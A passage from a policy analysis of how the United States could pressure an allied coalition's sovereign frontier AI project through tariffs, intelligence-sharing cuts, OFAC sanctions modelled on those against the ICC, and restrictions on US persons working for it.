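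| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | USTR finds that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce | No fixed maximum; lapses after four years unless an American industry asks to keep it | Usually up to a year |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | The president finds that a country discriminates against American commerce | 50% | 30 days after a proclamation |

Section 122 is the quickest tariff power to use, but it is poorly suited to targeting particular allies because it addresses a country's overall balance of payments and generally requires equal treatment of foreign countries. Trump used it to impose a 10 per cent global tariff from 24 February 2026. The Court of International Trade ruled two to one in May that he had exceeded his authority, but the tariff was still in place in July, shortly before it was due to expire.

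Section 338 would suit a sudden threat better, since it requires no agency investigation and allows a high tariff rate. Washington would need to show discrimination against American commerce, and a coalition could support that claim by requiring its ministries to buy from the sovereign developer. Before 2026 no president had used the law to impose tariffs, so an early attempt would probably go to court.

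Section 301 is the most plausible choice. Feng notes that the law defines commerce to include services and investment, so USTR could investigate the project as a subsidised competitor to American AI companies. In November 2026 USTR used the law to propose tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of excess factory production. The practices it wants to counteract include "financial and other support" for industry, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). A public company with $500 billion of state money would be an obvious target for the same complaint, even though it makes no goods.

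That investigation took eight months to produce its November proposal. Feng reports that a hearing will follow on 25 January 2027 and that the tariffs may start in February or March. A similar case opened at the project's launch would therefore be ready to produce tariffs around month 12, when the first large clusters start up on Leicht's schedule. USTR can also move faster. It proposed tariffs over forced labour on 2 June 2026, and they took effect on 24 July.

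The November proposal may offer an even shorter route. It sets headline rates of 20 to 40 per cent but caps them at the levels in each country's trade deal. For the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland the cap is 15 per cent, including ordinary duties. China's rate would double from 20 to 40 per cent if its truce with Washington failed. Once the tariffs are in force, Washington could threaten to lift an ally's cap in the same way, using an investigation it had already completed. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, says the administration is "sticking to" the caps, but both the August 2025 threat and the Greenland threat came after the EU agreed to its deal.

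### Tariffs on chips

Section 232 would let Washington put tariffs on chips themselves. In January 2026, about nine months after the Commerce Department began its investigation, Trump used it to put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, but exempted chips for American data centres. The 2025 trade deal caps any such tariff on European chips at 15 per cent.

The project would pay little or nothing under such a tariff. Chips sent from Taiwan to a data centre in Germany never pass through American customs, and a supplier could avoid routes that do. A broader tariff would do more damage to South Korea, which sells memory to American buyers, and could make it even less likely to join the coalition.

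Brookings thinks Washington could threaten to extend the tariff to chipmaking machines. Much of the cost of that extension would fall on factories that the United States is trying to build, because a chipmaker in Arizona can't buy an American substitute for ASML's most advanced equipment.

European retaliation could cost the project more than the original tariff. If the EU put a 10 per cent duty on American computing equipment, and $100 billion of the project's purchases counted as American, the project would owe $10 billion. To avoid that duty, the coalition would need to exempt its own suppliers or retaliate against other goods.

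### What an extra 10 per cent would cost

American imports of goods from the EU were worth about $600 billion in 2024. An extra 10 per cent on all of them would come to:

$600 billion × 0.10 = $60 billion a year

That is 48 per cent of the reference project's average yearly cost of $125 billion. Opponents of the project would certainly use the figure, but it greatly overstates what Europe would lose, because American importers pay the duty to the US Treasury. European companies lose only if they cut their prices to keep customers, or if they sell less.

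The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that Americans bore about 90 per cent of the cost of the 2025 tariffs, according to Almazora. A rough estimate of the European loss needs that share and the lost sales:

loss = a × D + m × S

Here D is the extra duty that the United States collects, a the share of it that exporters absorb through lower prices, S the value of lost sales, and m the share of those sales that companies can't make up by selling elsewhere or cutting costs. Suppose Americans buy 12 per cent less. Sales fall by $72 billion, and the duty on the remaining $528 billion is about $53 billion. If a is 10 per cent, as in New York, and m is assumed to be 20 per cent:

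0.1 × $53 billion + 0.2 × $72 billion ≈ $20 billion a year

This is about 16 per cent of the project's yearly cost and roughly 0.1 per cent of the EU's annual output. The result depends on guesses about how much Americans would buy and how easily exporters could find other customers. The 10 per cent share may also be too low. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on nearly every country, so buyers had few tariff-free suppliers to turn to. If it raised tariffs only on the EU, American shops could buy Japanese or Mexican goods instead, and European companies would have to cut prices further. If the share were 40 per cent, the loss would be about $36 billion.

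Leicht's budget includes $80 billion over four years, or $20 billion a year, to win political support. That equals the lower estimate, so a coalition could in principle compensate its exporters in full, but only by spending all of the money, for which he already has other uses. At the higher estimate, the coalition would need another $16 billion a year.

These sums understate the political damage, because the losses would be concentrated. A car plant that loses its American orders employs people in one town, and its managers know which officials to contact. The project's benefits would be spread across the economy and come years later, if they came at all. A finance minister would face requests for aid and lower tax receipts while still paying into a company with no product. Even a threat that Washington never carried out could lead exporters to postpone investment and lobby against the project.

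Feng quotes Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant, who considers Section 301 most damaging because it usually extends a dispute to trade, where the exporters that suffer may have no connection with the original issue. A French winegrower has no stake in a digital tax and would presumably prefer that France drop it. He would have even less reason to support a frontier AI developer.

### What would restrain Washington

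The largest restraint on US tariffs is that Americans pay most of the cost. The New York Fed estimated that the 2025 tariffs had added 2.9 percentage points to goods inflation by February 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, 62 per cent of respondents supported efforts to repeal Trump's tariffs. Senator Ron Wyden, the Democrat who will take over the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has promised to use every available tool against the tariffs.

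Such pressure sometimes leads to exemptions. In the summer of 2026 Trump put a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada retaliated. Before the midterms his administration eased the tariff for nine product categories. But it had already carried out its threat against Canada, a likely founding member of Leicht's coalition. It also proposed the Section 301 tariffs only weeks after losing the midterms. Analysts at the bank ING concluded that American protectionism "is becoming increasingly difficult to unwind".

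Courts have ruled against Trump's tariffs twice in 2026, but slowly, and the emergency tariffs of April 2025 lasted until February 2026. Small importers have also challenged the forced-labour tariffs, and the trade court heard their arguments on 30 September. The importers say USTR did not properly establish its case against dozens of trading partners, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026). A ruling in their favour would make it harder for Washington to build a quick Section 301 case against the project.

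Judges are less likely to help a coalition by examining the president's real motives. The Congressional Research Service's April 2025 edition quotes a long-standing ruling that a president's factual findings and "the motivations for his action are not subject to review". If Washington followed the correct procedure in a case about industrial subsidies, proof that officials wanted to stop an AI project would probably make no difference. Under another ruling the edition describes, Section 232 tariffs can continue indefinitely and the threat to national security need not be imminent.

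Even a victory in court would come too late for many exporters. In October US customs cleared nearly 16 million more import entries in just over two weeks as part of its tariff refunds, as Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase* reported. Refunds go to whoever paid the duty, usually an American importer, so a German company that lost a customer gets nothing.

Washington would also find it awkward to single out members of the EU, which has one market and one trade policy. American customs officials assess goods by country of origin, so a president can put tariffs on German goods and spare Italian ones. But a German car contains parts from many other members, whose factories would lose orders too, and some companies could move final production to a country without the tariffs. Six of the eight countries threatened over Greenland belonged to the EU, and the whole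 bloc prepared to respond.

A tariff on a product that only one country makes avoids much of this problem. Champagne comes only from France, so the June threat put pressure on Paris without costing German or Polish companies much. Washington could choose similar products for each of the project's main funders. The members it spared might then oppose retaliating against the US, since they would be risking their own exports to protect another country's.

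A tariff threat would be most effective in the months before governments paid their contributions, while parliaments were still debating them. Members couldn't withdraw their money afterwards, so a government that had already paid would save little by giving in. The legal delays wouldn't protect the coalition much during those debates, because a government may change its mind over a tariff that is still a year away.

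## Intelligence sharing: Ukraine in 2025, the Huawei warnings and New Zealand in 1985

A US president can cut intelligence sharing with an ally simply by ordering his agencies to stop, whereas a tariff needs a legal basis and often months of procedure. The ally cannot challenge the decision in court. The results of such cuts and threats have varied widely. Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, and Kyiv accepted US terms within days. In 2019 and 2020 American officials warned Germany and Britain that using Chinese equipment in their phone networks could lead the US to share less intelligence, and neither country gave way at the time. In 1985 Washington cut off much of the intelligence it supplied to New Zealand because the country refused to admit nuclear-armed ships, and New Zealand has refused them ever since.

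### How allies share intelligence

American agencies give allies several kinds of material, and losing each does harm at a different speed:

- Raw collection, such as intercepted calls and satellite images, which the ally's own analysts interpret. A gap may take months to show.
- Warning, such as an alert that someone has launched a missile. It is useless if it arrives ten minutes late.
- Targeting data, such as the coordinates of an ammunition dump, which armed forces need daily in a war and rarely otherwise.
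- Cyber-threat data, such as the addresses of servers that hackers use, or word that they have broken into a particular company.

Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* says practitioners think of intelligence sharing as a network of "pipes and valves". Each report carries a marking that lists the countries allowed to see it. An agency can drop one country from the list on one subject and keep sharing everything else, and that country may never learn that the report existed. Agencies do this every day to protect their sources, so an ally can't easily tell a hostile restriction from a routine one. Sharing also fails unintentionally, because it often lacks what CSIS (2025) called "the bureaucratic foundations needed to enable smooth relationships".

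The closest arrangement is the Five Eyes, which links the United States with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All four partners are on Leicht's widest list of coalition members.

### The pause for Ukraine in March 2025

Washington froze military aid to Ukraine at the start of March 2025, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, and stopped sharing intelligence at about the same time. *‘We will adapt’ — Ukraine’s soldiers say after US intel cut* (The Kyiv Independent) dates the intelligence cutoff to 5 March, while *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates it to 3 March. Sharing resumed on 11 March, six to eight days later. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said Trump had doubted whether Zelensky was "committed to the peace process" (*U.S. Freezes Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine*, The Moscow Times,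 2025).

The cut was broad but probably not total. It affected warnings of drone and missile strikes, according to a New York Times report summarized in Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025). *Ukrainian forces lose access to Maxar satellite imagery via the US* (Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues, 2025) reported that an American agency had also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images bought by the US government, including Maxar's. A Ukrainian officer told the Daily Herald that coordinates for strikes with American HIMARS rocket launchers had stopped arriving "in recent weeks", which would mean that part of the reduction began before it was announced. But a source in Dawn's *US cuts off intelligence-sharing with Ukraine* said Washington had only "partially" cut the flow of intelligence.

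Accounts conflict on the pause's military effect. A few days in, Ukraine's military reported little change at the front, and experts expected cities to suffer more. According to a later article in The Kyiv Independent, the pause significantly hampered operations, and the loss of Maxar's images was especially damaging. In the same week as the pause, Russia retook most of Ukraine's foothold in the Russian region of Kursk. The pause may have hastened this, but Russian drones had been cutting the Ukrainian supply road there since February.

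Ukraine still had its own drones and radio intercepts, and help from other countries. France offered more intelligence on 6 March, but this could not make up for the loss, according to GZERO Media's *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine*. The United States had nearly 250 military satellites, while NATO's other members had about 50 between them.

In return for the resumption, Kyiv agreed to a 30-day ceasefire if Russia accepted one too. Russia never accepted it in full, so Ukraine gave up little by agreeing. It is hard to say how much the intelligence pause contributed to the agreement, because Washington had frozen weapons deliveries too. Ratcliffe credited the pause with prompting a conciliatory letter from Zelensky, but Trump already had that letter on 4 March, the day before the pause began if the later dating is correct.

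### A cut that Washington denied

By August 2026 the United States had restored full intelligence sharing, which was making Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russia much more effective, according to Euromaidan Press' *US rebuilt full intelligence sharing with Ukraine*. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* notes that Washington reportedly began helping Ukraine hit Russian energy sites in October 2025. A year later it threatened to cut off intelligence because of those strikes, which Trump blamed for high diesel prices before the midterm elections. The threat also covered American weapons that European governments buy for Kyiv, according to Meduza's *US threatened to cut off weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2026).

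On 11 October Trump announced a ceasefire on energy targets, and Ukraine stopped hitting refineries for three days. Russian ballistic missiles struck Kyiv without American warning overnight on 12 and 13 October. On 15 October Zelensky said the refinery strikes would resume, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine to resume refinery strikes after U.S. cuts intelligence sharing, Starlink* (2026).

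American officials never admitted to a cut. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "there has been no pause" (Dominican Republic Post, *Rubio says there was no US pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv was told of a "failure", perhaps because of weather (PBS News, *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv*, 2026). Zelensky said the suspension lasted three days (IANS, *US intelligence blackout hurt Ukraine*, 2026). But *U.S. again failed to give early warning on Kyiv ballistic strike* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reported that another strike reached Kyiv without warning on 19 October, after sharing had supposedly resumed.

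The October episode is a better guide than the 2025 pause to what a coalition might face, because Washington could deny that the cut was deliberate. Members could hardly agree on countermeasures against what might have been a technical fault. But the cut was also less effective as pressure, because Ukraine was already complying with the ceasefire when the warnings failed and so had little reason to continue.

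### The Huawei warnings

The dispute over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, is closer to the AI case than a war is, because it concerned allies' choice of technology in peacetime. American officials feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on 5G mobile networks or disrupt them. In March 2019 Richard Grenell, the US ambassador to Germany, wrote to the country's economics minister that the United States could not keep intelligence cooperation at the same level if Huawei helped build the German network. In February 2020 he said, on Trump's instructions, that any country choosing an "untrustworthy" supplier would put high-level intelligence sharing at risk.

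Germany did not ban Huawei. A 2021 law let ministers block individual components, but the government and the phone companies did not agree on a timetable until July 2024. The companies would remove Chinese parts from the core of their networks by the end of 2026 and replace Chinese management software elsewhere by the end of 2029. By the time they agreed, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Germans much warier of depending on hostile suppliers. There is no public evidence that Washington ever carried out its threat.

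Britain also resisted at first. In January 2020 it barred Huawei from the core of its networks but let it supply up to 35 per cent of the rest. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had said shortly before that he had no reason to think intelligence ties with America would suffer. Two days after the decision, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo came to London and said the relationship would stay strong.

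Britain reversed the decision on 14 July 2020. It banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered phone companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The main change since the earlier decision was that in May the US Commerce Department had extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and others made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar chips whose security the centre could not vouch for, and ministers gave this as their reason for the reversal.

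The ministers' explanation may be incomplete. Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March, partly over the risk to the American alliance, and anger at China had grown over Hong Kong and the pandemic. Still, the chip rule changed the decision in two months, after the intelligence warning had failed to do so for over a year. American officials facing a sovereign AI project would probably remember that the chip rule worked.

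### New Zealand after 1985

In February 1985 New Zealand's Labour government turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut much of the military intelligence it had supplied. In August 1986 it formally suspended its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, their defence treaty with Australia. New Zealand wrote its nuclear ban into law in 1987 and has kept it since.

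The cut was less complete than it looked. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency kept working with its Five Eyes partners, as the journalist Nicky Hager documented in *Secret Power* (1996). In 1989 the agency opened a new station to intercept satellite communications. Full intelligence ties resumed in August 2009, according to a leaked American cable, more than 24 years after the quarrel began. Washington evidently wanted to punish the government in public without losing the intelligence New Zealand collected.

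New Zealand could hold out because it had no hostile neighbour and Australia kept sharing intelligence and training with it. Washington also chose not to add trade sanctions. The anti-nuclear policy was popular and cost taxpayers very little, unlike a $500 billion AI developer. A coalition that included Estonia and South Korea would be weaker on all of these points.

### Protecting the project from spies and hackers

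A frontier developer would be an obvious target for Chinese and Russian intelligence. American agencies could help protect it by warning it that hackers were inside its network or that a recruit had suspicious contacts. They are well placed to notice this because much of the world's data passes through American companies.

An early cut in intelligence sharing would do little immediate harm, since the project would not yet have a model worth stealing. But the project would be hiring some 3,000 people and building its networks at that time. A spy who joined in month 3 could still be there in month 24, when the project had its first frontier model. The cut could therefore cause losses that nobody noticed until much later, and the coalition might never find out whether an American tip would have prevented them.

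Some protection would remain if US agencies paused intelligence sharing. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike sell their own data on hackers, and a pause would not automatically stop them. European services also investigate Chinese and Russian espionage at home. Access to the best defensive AI models would be less secure because those models are American. In June 2026, foreign partners waited longer than American ones to regain access to Mythos 5.

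The United States might also spy on the project to learn how close it was to the frontier, and allied agencies might help without their governments' full knowledge. Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that Germany's foreign intelligence service had helped America's National Security Agency monitor European officials, as Just Security recalls. If the project asked American agencies to inspect its defences, it would be showing them where those defences were weak. It could reasonably accept their warnings but refuse them access to its networks.

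### Dividing the coalition

The greater danger is to the coalition's unity, because some members depend on American intelligence far more than others. The table gives a rough comparison. Its assessment of what each member would lose is partly a judgement, since governments keep the details secret.

| Member or possible member | Main military threat | What it would miss most | What Washington receives |
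|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, the Baltic states, Finland | Russia | Missile warning; tracking of Russian forces | Reporting on Russia from close range |
| Germany | Russia | Missile warning; tips about terrorism | Large bases, including Ramstein |
| France | Russia, less directly | Missile warning; it has its own spy satellites and nuclear weapons | Reporting from Africa and the Middle East |
| Canada | Missiles and bombers crossing the Arctic | Warning through NORAD, the joint air-defence command | Arctic radar sites |
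| Australia | China | Five Eyes reporting on Asia | The joint satellite station at Pine Gap |
| Britain | Russia | Five Eyes signals intelligence | Radar and listening stations |
| Japan | China, North Korea | Missile warning | Bases, radars, reporting on both countries |
| South Korea | North Korea | Missile warning; satellite images of the North | Reporting on North Korea |

Washington could threaten countries selectively, for example by telling Warsaw or Seoul privately that intelligence cooperation would be easier if they stayed out of the project. A finance minister can estimate what a tariff would cost and budget for compensation, but no payment from the coalition would replace a missile warning. Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea might stay out to protect their security ties with Washington. If they did, Washington would have achieved its aim without withholding any intelligence.

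Neighbours would normally need American permission to pass American intelligence on to an excluded member. They could share their own findings freely, but these might not include a warning the member would otherwise have received from the United States.

The Ukrainian and New Zealand cases suggest that timing would matter as much as exposure. Kyiv accepted American terms in 2025 in the middle of a war, when the terms were easy to accept. New Zealand was at peace and could wait. Poland might ignore a threat in a quiet year and give in to the same threat if Russian troops were gathering on its border. A coalition therefore can't treat a member's refusal to yield in year one as evidence of what it would do in year three.

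According to CSIS, the 2025 pause led Europeans to fear similar treatment, and the Trump administration had begun to link Europe's military dependence to trade and technology disputes. Threatening NATO members would still be a much larger step than pausing help for Ukraine, with which the United States has no defence treaty. A threat would weaken deterrence against Russia as soon as it became public, so the United States would probably hint at a pause privately rather than announce one.

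### What Washington would give up

American agencies also depend on allies. Without South Korea and Japan, they could miss critical intelligence about North Korea, according to Just Security's *A Crisis for U.S. Intelligence Alliances*. Pine Gap, in central Australia, controls American spy satellites and relays data about missile launches. Britain hosts a missile-warning radar at Fylingdales, and Denmark allows another at Pituffik in Greenland. The United States could not quickly replace these sites, because their value depends on where they are.

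Allies have already withheld intelligence from Washington. In late 2025 Britain and Canada reportedly stopped sharing information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because they believed American strikes on the boats were illegal, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated*. The restriction covered only that subject. A coalition could similarly withhold intelligence that Washington particularly valued.

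Closing a base would be much harder. Australia would lose its share of what Pine Gap collects, and Poland would be foolish to send American troops away to protect an AI company. The members that could withhold the most often have the most to lose, so a full counter-threat isn't very believable. Small restrictions are more plausible, and the United States would mostly notice them as late reports and missing warnings.

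The current administration might not weigh these losses properly. The Pentagon is reviewing its intelligence facilities in Europe, and the Atlantic Council worries that politics will influence the result. Career officials, who know what allies contribute, would probably argue against cutting intelligence sharing. If the president ordered a cut, they could also soften it, much as working-level cooperation with New Zealand continued.

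### What Europe could replace in late 2026

Europe has become better able to supply Ukraine with intelligence since the first pause. *Can Europe Fill the Gap?* (Bohdanets, 2026) concludes that Europe can now replace American signals intelligence and satellite images for Ukraine if governments coordinate what they collect. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Nobody outside the two governments can check that figure, and even if France does supply two-thirds by volume, the remaining third could include the most important intelligence.

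Missile warning is the clearest gap. American satellites can spot a ballistic missile at launch, and Bohdanets finds that Europe still has no equivalent in space. In October 2026, 19 months after the first pause exposed the problem, Ukraine's air force detected the missiles aimed at Kyiv only when they were in flight, too late for a full alert. France and Germany agreed in October 2025 to develop a joint early-warning system, but building and launching the satellites will take years.

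Buying images commercially helps only if the seller is outside American control. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said losing free American images would not be catastrophic while Ukraine's paid contracts continued, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Intel chief outlines Ukraine's critical reliance on US intelligence support*. But some of those contracts were with American companies. Radar images from the Finnish company ICEYE, or photographs from Airbus satellites, would be safer from an American order to stop supply.

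The European Commission is also setting up an intelligence cell to combine reports from national services and EU bodies. It will not collect its own intelligence, and several governments are reluctant to share more of theirs with Brussels. Sweden has approved a new civilian foreign intelligence agency and Japan is creating its first centralised intelligence body since the Second World War, but both will need time to recruit sources.

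Europe is better prepared to replace cyber-threat data. Britain, France and Germany have capable national cybersecurity agencies that could monitor the project's networks from its first day. Europe has also begun to reduce its reliance on American public services. In April 2025 the catalogue of software flaws that security teams worldwide use came within a day of losing its US funding. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database the following month.

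The project could therefore manage without most American intelligence, at some extra risk of theft. But its eastern and Asian members would still need American missile warning, which no European system will replace during the project's first two years.

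## Staff and services: sanctions on the International Criminal Court and limits on US persons

Washington can also forbid American companies and citizens to deal with a named person or organisation. It has banned dealings with officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) since February 2025, and on 9 October 2026 it extended the ban to the court itself. The ICC, in The Hague, tries war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its 125 member states include almost every country Leicht wants in his coalition. Washington objects to the court's investigations in Afghanistan and Palestine and to its November 2024 arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

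### What the court and its officials lost

The sanctions first targeted the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, and that banks in Britain, his home country, had blocked his accounts. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, later told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. A Canadian judge, Kimberly Prost, lost her credit cards. According to *Stängda konton* (Andersen, 2026), blocked cards and frozen accounts were still common among the court's senior lawyers in August 2026.

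Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended services to the ICC. A spokesperson acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" but said the company had been in contact with the court throughout. Both statements can be true, since the official lost his account while the court kept its software. Microsoft also told The New York Times that it had since changed its policies, and that four judges whom the United States sanctioned that June had kept their email. The effect on a customer evidently depends partly on how the company's lawyers interpret the sanctions order.

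The court decided not to rely on those lawyers. In October 2025 Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The change affected only about 1,800 workstations, yet 11 months later the court was still dealing with its reliance on American technology. Anderson (2026) interviewed the scholar Benjamin Thorne about it at that time in *US sanctions*, and Thorne suggested that Washington may see the court as "an institutional pilot".

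### How a listing works

The sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs, but the ruling did not affect its ordinary uses, which are freezing property and banning transactions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. For the ICC, he found that any effort to investigate or prosecute certain protected persons was such a threat, according to the *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* of OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. OFAC then adds names to a public list.

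Once a party is listed, US persons must freeze any of its property that they hold and may not supply it with money, goods or services. "US persons" are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. A deliberate violation can bring 20 years in prison. Washington had listed 17 persons under its ICC sanctions before October, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), and the ICC says 13 of its judges and prosecutors have been sanctioned. Washington added the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane, in August, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026).

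Foreign companies have no general duty to comply with the sanctions, but many do. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order* identifies two risks for them. A foreign company is liable if it causes an American one to violate the sanctions, as a Dutch bank might by sending a dollar payment through New York. Washington can also sanction a foreign company for giving "material support" to someone already under sanctions. A bank that earns a few hundred euros a year from a judge's account has little reason to take either risk.

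Some suppliers stop serving the court before sanctions require them to. According to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court in September 2026. Washington listed the court itself weeks later. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft also stopped working with the court in September. The Microsoft claim needs more caution because Russian media have a stake in the story, as the court has sought Vladimir Putin's arrest since 2023.

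Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reported that the October sanctions would cut the court off from American finance, technology companies and even dollars, with six months for American suppliers to end their business. But one of the licences that OFAC (2026) issued the same day covers telecommunications and enterprise software. According to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying a Dutch newspaper, the licence lets American companies go on supplying and maintaining the court's software with no end date. Washington therefore protected its software companies' sales to an institution it had promised to dismantle, although OFAC can revoke the licence at any time.

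### Europe's blocking statute

The EU could respond with its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU has put on a list. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen called it the "nuclear option", and the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still would not say whether the EU would use it, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. One of the temporary licences ends on 7 April 2027.

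In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) wants the Commission to activate the statute before then. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court wants the same in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), saying that American sanctions otherwise determine what Europeans may do in Europe.

The statute's record is poor. The EU extended it to renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but large European companies left Iran anyway. After Telekom Deutschland cut off an Iranian bank's phone and internet lines in Germany, the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company could escape the statute's ban on complying with the sanctions if obeying the ban would cause disproportionate losses. About half of the Telekom group's revenue came from America. Activating the statute would help suppliers with little American business, who could tell Washington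 that European law left them no choice. It would do less to stop a large bank or cloud company from withdrawing.

### Cloud hosting, code and payroll

A listing would be the broadest lever Washington could use against the reference project. It would cut off the project's supply of American chips, coding agents and cloud services at once, and it could also deter European banks, insurers and builders. Under a Treasury rule, it would also cover any company at least half owned by the project, so Mistral and Cohere would lose their American suppliers if the project had bought them.

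The table estimates how long the project would need to replace each service or group of people.

| Need | Replacement | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Email and documents | Open-source packages on the project's own servers | Weeks |
| Code repositories | Open-source software in place of Microsoft's GitHub | Days to weeks |
| Payroll | Euro payments through a member's treasury or a bank with no American business | Weeks, if prepared |
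| Hosting for ordinary systems | European cloud companies | One to several months |
| Rented training chips | State supercomputers | No full replacement before the project's own clusters run |
| Chip-design software | None for the most advanced chips | Years |
| Researchers from American labs | Other recruits, trained by the project | One to several years |

Code is easy to protect because each programmer's copy normally contains the project's full history. The project would lose discussions and automated tests stored on GitHub unless it had copied them. It could avoid most of this disruption by running its own repositories and openDesk from the first day, whereas the ICC had to move people who already used Microsoft's products.

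Payroll needs more thought because the project would owe its researchers about $1 billion a month. Even a state-owned bank may not be a safe way to pay them. Germany's KfW, for example, raises much of its money in dollars and would have a lot to lose from US sanctions. A coalition member's treasury could pay salaries directly in euros, but staff's own banks might still close their accounts, and their Visa and Mastercard cards might stop working.

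Three American companies hold 70 per cent of the European cloud hosting market, according to ECFR, while European companies' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2025. Microsoft has promised to sue if Washington orders it to shut down European services, and Amazon offers a cloud under local European control. ECFR doubts that either safeguard would work, because the parent companies must obey American law and Washington could extend an order to their subsidiaries.

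Moving the data is the smaller problem. Ten petabytes, a plausible size for a large collection of training data, would take about nine days over a 100-gigabit connection:

8 × 10¹⁶ bits / 10¹¹ bits per second = 800,000 seconds

OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025) gave American suppliers about a month to stop supplying the officials listed in June 2025. A month would be long enough for the project to move its files, if it had somewhere to put them, but not to replace tens of thousands of rented chips. Even six months might not be enough for that.

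Chip-design software would matter only if the coalition developed its own processors. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the US-based software arm of Germany's Siemens dominate the market. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told all three that they needed licences to sell to China, then lifted the requirement about six weeks later. A longer block on sales to the coalition would barely affect the project's first two years but could rule out a home-grown chip by the fourth.

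### The rules on US persons

Washington can also restrict what Americans do for a foreign employer without listing the employer. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced that, from 12 October, US persons would need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if they used no American goods or technology. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 Chinese chip companies. At least one, Gerald Yin of the toolmaker AMEC, later regained Chinese citizenship.

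A year later BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or in closely allied countries. This is somewhat reassuring for a coalition, but officials could leave a similar exemption out of the next rule.

A similar rule could do great harm to the project because Leicht wants its technical staff to come largely from American labs. Suppose two thirds of some 3,150 senior researchers and technical staff come from there, and half of those are US persons:

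3,150 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1,050

The project would lose a third of its technical workforce. Both fractions are guesses. The loss would fall to about 420 people if US persons made up only a fifth of the recruits from American labs, but they could include those who know best how to train a frontier model.

Under the rule, a researcher's nationality matters more than where they used to work. A German researcher on a temporary work visa in San Francisco stops being a US person on leaving the country, so the rule would not stop them from joining the project in Munich. A permanent resident could give up that status and a citizen could renounce citizenship, but wealthy people who do so may owe tax as if they had sold everything they own, including shares in an AI lab. The coalition could pay that tax, but it couldn't promise anyone an easy return to America. It would do better to recruit its own nationals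 first and to avoid opening an office in the United States, where the rule would cover every employee.

The legal basis for such a rule is uncertain. The export-control statute lets Commerce regulate Americans' activities only in certain fields, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and support for foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS justified the China rule on the grounds of weapons and military uses. An allied AI company seems to fall outside these fields, but Leicht expects the project's first customers to be governments and compares the project to a "vital defence contractor". Washington could argue on that basis that the project's staff are supporting foreign security services.

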